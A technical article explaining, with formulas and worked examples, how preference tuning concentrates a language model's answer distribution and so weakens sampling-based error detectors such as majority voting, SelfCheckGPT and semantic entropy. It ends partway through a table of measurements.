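# Reduced Output Diversity After Preference Tuning and Its Effect on Self-Consistency Detectors

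## Detecting errors by sampling the same question several times

Large language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. Self-consistency detectors try to catch these errors without a reference work or a human expert. They ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the answer is wrong. Companies that build chat assistants train their models to give answers that people prefer, and this preference tuning tends to make a model's answers to a question more alike. A tuned model may then give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the detector finds no disagreement and misses the error. How much tuning weakens a detector depends on the distribution the answers are sampled from and on what the detector computes.

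### A distribution over answers

Given some text, a language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question, and sampling means drawing answers from that distribution. Each token is drawn at random, and a different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

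Developers can reshape the next-token distribution with a setting called temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) describes the calculation as raising each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

p_t(x) = p(x)^(1/t) / Σ p(x′)^(1/t)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while raising it to 2 flattens the distribution to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. It returns the same answer on every run, so a detector that compares samples has to draw them at a temperature above zero.

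*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes a drawback of sampling at temperature 1. The tail of very improbable tokens is unreliable, and an occasional draw from it can spoil a text. Two common methods cut off this tail. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. Lowering the temperature also improves quality but reduces diversity, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) points out, and the detectors need some diversity to work.

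### From base model to chat model

Training shapes the distribution in stages. A base model has been through only the first, pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue the pattern by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. To get answers from a base model, experimenters often put a few worked questions and answers before the real question.

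Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers with the same next-token loss as pretraining, which teaches it to respond to a question with an answer.

Preference tuning, which usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of answers preferred by people or by a model used in their place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert notes that SFT updates the model token by token, whereas RLHF evaluates the whole response and also provides negative feedback about answers to avoid.

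Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen reference copy of the model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker instead of human preferences. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to add up the primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the checker runs tests. *Tülu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, describes a family of open models trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. According to Lambert, the developers used roughly a million example answers, a million preference pairs and ten thousand checkable prompts. Other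 developers reorder the stages or run many rounds of them, so "chat model", meaning any model after instruction and preference tuning, includes models trained in quite different ways.

### Counting votes

The simplest detector is the majority share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer. It grew out of a method for improving answers that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted models to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to each problem at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding put the distance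 between the stops at 40 miles, while two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 miles with different reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they proposed treating a low share as a sign of low confidence. The model's own probabilities lacked this information. After adjustment for length, they were nearly equal across solutions, and weighting the votes by them changed the results very little.

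Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, but longer text needs another way to check whether two samples agree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generates a main passage at temperature 0, then draws 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. It compares each sentence of the main passage with each of the 20 samples and averages the results into a score, where 0 means that the samples support the sentence and 1 means that the sentence is probably invented.

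They tried five kinds of comparison. One uses a small natural language inference classifier, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. In another, a language model answers Yes or No to whether the sample supports the sentence. A Yes counts as 0, a No as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. If 14 of the 20 samples lead to a No, five to a Yes and one to an unusable reply, the sentence's average score is 14.5/20, or 0.725. The other three use sentence similarity, automatically generated questions and the frequency of word sequences. All five need only the text of the answers, so they also work on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

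### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wanted a single number for the spread of free-form answers. The obstacle was that one answer has many wordings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, and an ordinary measure of spread counts them as a disagreement. Their method, semantic entropy, first draws several answers, then sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and finally computes the entropy of the distribution over groups:

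SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

Here p(C) is the probability of meaning group C, and the sum runs over all groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues used an inference classifier for the comparison and tested it on 300 hand-labelled answers. The classifier was right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supporting passage.

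There are two ways to obtain p(C). One adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the sampled answers in a group. The other, the discrete variant, takes the share of samples that fall into the group, which again requires only text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that the two perform about equally well. They computed the entropy from ten answers drawn at temperature 1, but judged correctness on a separate answer drawn at temperature 0.1. The detector thus uses the spread of answers to a question to predict whether the model's best single answer is correct.

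Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, illustrate the idea with the capital of Canada. Suppose that four of ten samples give Toronto, three Ottawa, two Montreal and one Vancouver. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, their terms in the sum are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, for a semantic entropy of 1.28. Li and colleagues use base 2, which would give 1.85, but the choice of base does not affect the ranking. If all ten samples give Ottawa, in whatever wording, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If no two samples agree, the entropy reaches its maximum for ten samples, 2.30 with natural logarithms.

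| Ten samples split as | Majority share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9/1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 5/5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4/3/2/1 | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| 5/1/1/1/1/1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

A larger majority share usually comes with lower entropy. But in the last two rows, 5/1/1/1/1/1 has both the larger majority and the larger entropy, because majority share ignores how the minority answers divide.

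Mistakes in grouping the samples directly affect the score. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them into two groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the samples did not conflict.

### Why disagreement should indicate error

All of these detectors rely on the assumption that correct answers recur across samples while invented ones vary. Manakul and colleagues trace this difference to pretraining. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of the name gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are likely to have similar probabilities, so repeated samples will probably name different ones. For reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that correct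 solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree.

The premise is more about how errors are distributed across answers than how many there are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If seven different wrong answers share the other 70% equally, each gets 10%, and the correct answer wins the vote with enough samples. If one wrong answer gets the whole 70%, more samples make it more certain to win, and its share of the vote settles at 0.7, which looks like fairly good agreement.

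Kuhn and colleagues tested whether sampled answers vary more when the model is wrong, using ten samples per question from OPT-30B, a base model. On TriviaQA, the samples contained an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77, so right answers on TriviaQA varied slightly more than wrong answers on CoQA. The amount of variation therefore means little by itself, and a detector works only to the extent that variation differs between right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. This also means that a general loss of diversity need not hurt detection. If tuning halved the entropy of the answers to every question, the detector would still rank the questions in the same order of risk.

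### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the OPT-30B experiment, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the gap in scatter was wider, and 0.77 on CoQA.

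AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is the match between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence as the probability of the most common meaning, estimated from samples. This is majority share applied to meanings. A model calibrated in this sense correctly answers 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch in one number. The standard version sorts answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The paper uses a smoothed variant.

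A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor expected calibration error (ECE), or the reverse. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. All ten samples agree on each question it gets right, and nine of ten agree on each question it gets wrong. Every wrong answer then has a lower majority share than every right one, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.95 would catch all four errors. But treating the majority share as the probability of being right gives each wrong answer a 90% chance, and the ECE is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Now suppose the majority share is 0.6 on all ten questions and the model again gets six right. The ECE is 0, but every question has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. Evidence that tuning damages calibration therefore does not by itself show that it damages error detection.

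### When wrong answers recur

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues set aside cases where a model is consistently wrong, such as when its training data contained a common misconception. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call wrong answers that recur in every sample self-consistent errors. If all ten samples name Toronto as the capital of Canada, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if all ten name Ottawa.

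A simple case shows how unanimous errors limit a detector. Suppose the samples are unanimous whenever the model is right. If they are also unanimous on a fifth of its wrong answers, those errors get the same score as the correct answers, and the AUROC can be no higher than 0.9. If they are unanimous on four fifths of the wrong answers, the maximum drops to 0.6.

A wrong answer can produce a unanimous vote even when its probability is below 1. An answer with a probability of 0.9 fills all ten samples about 35% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.99 about 90% of the time. Ten samples may therefore not reveal differences in probability that could, in principle, separate right answers from wrong ones. If preference tuning pushes both right and wrong answers into that range, the detector gives errors its lowest risk score.

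## Why preference tuning concentrates probability on few answers

RLHF raises the reward of a model's answers while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The best compromise between these aims has an exact formula. Under this formula, a small difference in reward can turn a spread of answers into one dominant answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### The objective and its optimum

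For a question x, RLHF looks for the distribution π over answers y that maximizes

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the model being tuned, where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference tuning, usually taken right after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

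Without the KL term, the best policy is to always give the highest-scoring answer, because the average reward is largest when all the probability is on that answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that maximizing reward alone therefore collapses the model's distribution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that split human raters 51 to 49. A reward model that accurately reflects this split scores the first answer slightly higher, so a model trained only on reward never gives the second.

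With the KL term, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which is when π equals π*.

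Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference distribution as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. For a factual question, this update would be sensible if a higher reward were evidence that an answer is true and if β weighted that evidence properly.

### A small edge in reward

Suppose the reference model is a base model that, when asked for the capital of Canada, answers Toronto 40% of the time, Ottawa 30%, Montreal 20% and Vancouver 10%. The reward model scores Toronto 0.3 higher than the other three, which all get the same score. With β = 0.1, Toronto's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.3/0.1), or 20.1, from 0.40 to 8.03. The other weights still add up to 0.60, so Toronto's new probability is 8.03/8.63 = 0.93. Ottawa falls to 0.035, Montreal to 0.023 and Vancouver to 0.012.

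The semantic entropy of this distribution drops from 1.28 to 0.32. The chance that ten samples all name the same city rises from about 1 in 10,000 for the base model to about 49% after tuning. A self-consistency detector would give this wrong answer its lowest risk score in nearly half of all runs.

An edge of 0.3 is small. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. A difference of 0.3 corresponds to a preference of 57 to 43. The reward model can represent this near-tie correctly, and the tuned model will still name Toronto 93% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

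| β | Factor for Toronto | Probability of Toronto | Chance that ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.47 | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 2.72 | 0.64 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 0.93 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 0.996 | 96% |

If Ottawa had the same reward edge, the probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.30 to 0.90 at β = 0.1, and all ten samples would agree about a third of the time. This concentration helps a detector when the favoured answer is correct but harms it when the answer is wrong. Rewards are likely to favour wrong answers wherever they reflect something other than truth.

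Style is one such thing. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading preference models all have strong biases towards formats such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. A bonus for format changes how often the model names each city only if the format is more common in answers naming some cities than others. Suppose half of the Toronto answers have the favoured format, but only a fifth of the answers naming other cities do. A bonus of 0.3 for the format, again with β = 0.1, then raises Toronto's probability from 0.40 to 0.59. If the format were equally common for every city, the bonus would make the wording more uniform without changing the cities' probabilities, so it would not affect a detector that groups answers by meaning.

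### Raters who favour the familiar

Familiarity is a more troublesome source of reward, because it depends directly on which answers the base model already finds probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias: people tend to prefer text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. They use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

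r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to the question. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β) · exp((α/β) log π_ref(y|x))

The last factor is π_ref(y|x) raised to the power α/β, and ε(x) cancels because it is the same for all answers. Combining the two powers of π_ref leaves

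π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ larger than one. Among answers with equal r_true, the tuned distribution is the reference distribution raised to the power γ and renormalized, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/γ over whole answers. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, γ is 2. Squaring the four probabilities in the Canadian example gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.30 gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Toronto gains because it was already the most common answer. Real answers to a factual question differ in truth, but if raters cannot tell which city is the capital, their preferences won't reflect that difference.

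Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a data set with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and measured how probable each response was under two large base models. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. They also tested four preference data sets with five other base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One of these data sets used GPT-4's judgements instead of human ones.

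These estimates of α need converting before they go into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of equal length, dividing α by the number of tokens converts it. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a one-token answer would have γ = 6.7, and the probability of Toronto would rise from 0.40 to 0.87. For a 20-token answer, γ would be only about 1.29, and the probability would rise to 0.44. These results are extrapolations, since HelpSteer's ratings are of full responses to prompts, not short factual answers. Matching on correctness also leaves other differences in quality. Text to which a base model assigns high probability may be clearer as well as more familiar, in which case some of α measures a reasonable preference, though the effect on the shape of the distribution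 would be the same.

A better reward model doesn't remove this effect. Zhang and colleagues trace the bias to the preference data, so a reward model that predicts the raters' preferences perfectly will reproduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more preference data of the same kind doesn't remove it either.

Typicality bias may do less harm to detectors than this suggests. Suppose two questions have two possible answers each, and the base model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time on the first and 80% on the second. With γ = 2, these shares rise to 69% and 94%. The chance of ten identical samples rises from 0.6% to 2.5% on the first question and from 11% to about 55% on the second. The second question still looks safer, and the gap between them has grown. The detector loses the ability to distinguish them only at much larger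 values of γ, when both questions produce unanimous samples almost every time. A reward edge unrelated to the base model's probabilities does more damage because it can change which question looks safer. If the favourite answer to one question stays at 80% while an answer to another rises from 40% to 93%, as in the Toronto example, the second question looks safer even though the base model was less certain about it.

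### From majority preference to near-certainty

Xiao and colleagues asked what the optimum does to differences of opinion. Their standard is a model whose answers match the raters' preferences, so that a 70 to 30 preference for coffee over tea leads it to suggest coffee 70% of the time. For two answers, the KL-regularized optimum can be written in terms of odds:

tuned odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

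The preference odds are the odds that a rater chooses the first answer under the Bradley–Terry model. The tuned model matches the raters only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. When β is 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, so even with an evenly split reference model, preference odds of 7 to 3 become about 4,800 to 1, and the tuned model almost never gives the minority answer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. It occurs even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

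The reference model can cause a collapse too. If it gives one answer nearly all the probability, a moderate preference for another answer won't overcome that. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference models' relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while those of the reward models were more evenly spread. Response length may explain part of this, since a long response is usually far less probable than a short one even if both have the same meaning. A large difference in probability between two responses is therefore weak evidence that their meanings differ in probability.

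The theory also has a different goal from error detection. Xiao and colleagues require a model to match human preferences only on questions without a single correct answer. On a factual question, the useful standard is calibration, and a model shouldn't name Toronto 30% of the time just because 30% of raters do. Preference collapse affects calibration indirectly, by turning a small majority among raters who don't know the answer into a large majority among the samples.

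Xiao and colleagues assume, as working hypotheses, that the language model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the global optimum. Their own runs stayed well short of the extreme concentration possible at that optimum. When they lowered β from 1 to 0.1 in standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B, output entropy fell only from 1.05 to 0.92. They also note that reward models often overfit their training comparisons, so β may partly correct the scale of the reward.

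### Why the KL term offers limited protection

The KL term holds the model near its starting distribution, which prevents answers from losing all their probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, as long as β is above zero and the rewards are finite, every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some at the optimum. Using the same formula, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, not all high-reward answers end up with high probability. Both results are correct, because an answer can keep some probability and still be unlikely. In the worked example, Vancouver keeps a probability of 0.012, so ten samples will include it only about 11% of the time.

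GX-Chen and colleagues compare pairs of answers by taking the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If two answers start with equal probability, the ratio of their probabilities after tuning grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable, so the other answer would not appear in any practical number of samples.

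When the two answers start with different probabilities, β determines which one the trained model favours. In one simulation, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the less familiar one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained model favoured the familiar answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. The two are balanced only when β is close to a particular value, which differs from pair to pair.

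Some developers have tried reversing the direction of the KL divergence, averaging over the reference model's answers instead of the tuned model's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this version has a different family of optimal distributions, but that these also concentrate when β is low, contrary to the common intuition that it spreads probability over all good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the concentration to the reward term itself and describes the KL term as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully.

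Like the theory of preference collapse, this argument applies to the optimum, not to the training path. It shows that better optimization would not restore diversity, because a perfectly trained model would be the most concentrated. How concentrated an actual model becomes also depends on when training stops, how large the reward differences are and how spread out the reference model was. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is accordingly a little milder. It drops the word "unimodal" and describes distributions that tend to concentrate under common settings.

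### Margins without a limit in DPO

DPO starts from the same optimum but uses it in reverse. Solving the formula for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for all answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the first part the implicit reward. In a comparison between a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the shared term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a loss:

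L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and Δ is the margin by which training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 when βΔ is 1 to 0.05 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5, but it never reaches zero.

Disagreement among raters would limit the margin, βΔ. If many people compared the same two answers and 70% chose the first, the average loss would be lowest at βΔ = log(7/3), or about 0.85. A larger margin would raise the loss on the 30% of labels that favor the second answer by more than it lowered the loss on the rest. But a pair with only one label looks like a unanimous preference, for which the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. RLHF with an explicit KL term has a finite optimum whenever the rewards are finite. In DPO, β only scales the margin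 inside the loss, so on a pair with one label it slows the margin's growth but doesn't stop it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports that Azar and colleagues demonstrated this kind of overfitting in a small synthetic experiment. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), avoided it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, apply the argument to factual errors. They consider a pair about a fact that the reference model doesn't know, where both answers start with similarly low probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative at every finite Δ, so each training step increases the margin. They conclude that the model reduces its loss by becoming more certain of its top token, which drives the entropy towards zero.

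The last step doesn't follow from the loss alone. Δ compares two answers, so it can grow when the rejected answer becomes rarer, even if the preferred answer doesn't become common. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6 to Δ, and the freed probability could go to any other answer or to several. An unbounded margin therefore allows extreme concentration but doesn't guarantee it, and we need experiments to find out how often it happens.

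Huang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The model made 1,615 such errors before DPO, 1,630 after one pass, 2,409 after eight and 2,137 after ten. The average gap between the raw scores of the two most likely tokens grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the tenth. A gap of 3.61 makes the top token about 37 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 4.51 makes it about 91 times as probable. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9% over the same period.

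The margins grew with repeated training, as the theory predicts, but a single pass changed little. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth. Unlimited margins are mainly a risk of prolonged training on the same pairs. They can't explain most of this Mistral model's confident errors, because the model already made those errors before the experiment began.

### How the SFT loss differs

The SFT loss is −log π(y|x), averaged over the example answers. Suppose 70% of the example answers to a question are Ottawa and 30% are Toronto. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives Ottawa 0.99 and Toronto 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, because each Toronto example has a loss of 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

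Average reward has no such penalty. It is linear in the probabilities, so moving another percentage point to the higher-scoring answer always raises it by the same amount, and only the KL term limits the shift. The reward model itself uses a logarithmic loss, and Xiao and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its optimum reproduces the raters' true preferences. In the Toronto example, the reward model can learn that the preference is only 57 to 43. The next step, training the language model to maximize the score, loses the information about how divided the raters were.

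But SFT only matches the answer frequencies in its examples, which may cover few answers. If each question comes with one example answer, repeated passes will push that answer's probability towards 1. Some developers sample answers from a model, keep those with high rewards and use them as SFT data. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as fitting a distribution that already favours high-reward answers. The loss still penalizes confidence that the examples don't support, but the examples now cover a narrower set of answers.

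SFT can also reduce diversity. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that token entropy in one model family fell during both SFT and DPO, but more during DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work in which some models lost the most diversity during SFT and others during DPO. It also finds that some combinations of model and data set produce outputs more varied than the target, so collapse is not inevitable.

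### Sharpening towards what a checker accepts

The formula for the optimum also applies to RLVR. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for all others, it multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by exp(1/β). In the Canadian example with β = 0.1, a checker that accepts only Ottawa would raise that answer's probability from 0.30 to more than 0.999. Probability concentrates more than in the RLHF example, but on the correct answer. Familiarity and formatting do not add to the reward, as long as the checker can parse the answer.

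GX-Chen and colleagues point out that accepted answers keep their relative probabilities after tuning. If a mathematics problem has two valid solutions and the reference model finds one nine times as often as the other, the tuned model will too, whatever the value of β. Lowering β only removes wrong answers. The imbalance matters little for error detection when both solutions end in the same number, since the detector compares final answers.

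If the model never produces an answer the checker accepts, all its samples for that problem earn a reward of 0. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference distribution, so the checker does not favour one wrong answer over another. But an RLHF reward model gives wrong answers different scores, so the highest-scoring one gains probability even if all of them are false.

This advantage is certain only for questions that the checker has scored. Detectors are used on new questions, where training may have made the model's answers more consistent without making them correct. Liu cites an analysis in which RLVR raised token entropy but lowered the entropy of final answers. The reasoning in such a model's samples may vary more while their final answers agree more often, and a vote over those answers measures only the agreement.

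## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training

The theory predicts that tuning concentrates probability, but not by how much in a real model. Published measurements differ widely, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers measure different kinds of diversity. Ten answers to one question can vary in wording, in meaning or in final answer. "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" differ only in wording. "Ottawa" and "Ottawa, which Queen Victoria chose in 1857" also differ in meaning, because the second makes an extra claim, but they give the same final answer. "Ottawa" and "Toronto" differ in all three. A majority vote depends on final answers, and semantic entropy depends on meanings. Differences in wording alone should affect neither, so losing them should not make a detector worse.

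Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early attempt to measure these kinds of variety separately. They drew 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs, using versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT and after RLHF. They used separate scores for the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and the contradictions found by an inference classifier. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a given input compared with SFT. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and following instructions, where many different outputs can be good. The comparison doesn't measure any variety lost during SFT.

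Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per question at a temperature of 0.6. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that target popular misconceptions, the score for diversity of wording rose from 0.46 for the base model to 0.64 for the finished chat model. The average distance between the answers' embeddings, which measures how much they differ in meaning, fell from 0.353 to 0.115. Comparing only the wording would therefore have suggested that diversity had increased.

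### Single-cluster rates before and after tuning

Liu counted how many groups a model's sampled answers fall into, which is closer to what a detector computes. For each TruthfulQA question, Liu sampled ten answers at temperature 1, capped them at 40 tokens and grouped them by letter overlap. The overlap between two answers is the number of adjacent character pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. Two answers with an overlap of at least 0.4 go into the same group, and groups merge if any of their members meet that threshold. The single-cluster rate is the share of questions for which all ten answers fall into one group, so that semantic entropy is zero.

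Liu compared models on the first 200 questions, with all weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory:

| Model | Training | Single-cluster rate | Average groups in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chat | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral-7B) | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
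| Tülu 3 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Chat | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Chat | 1.0% | 7.87 |

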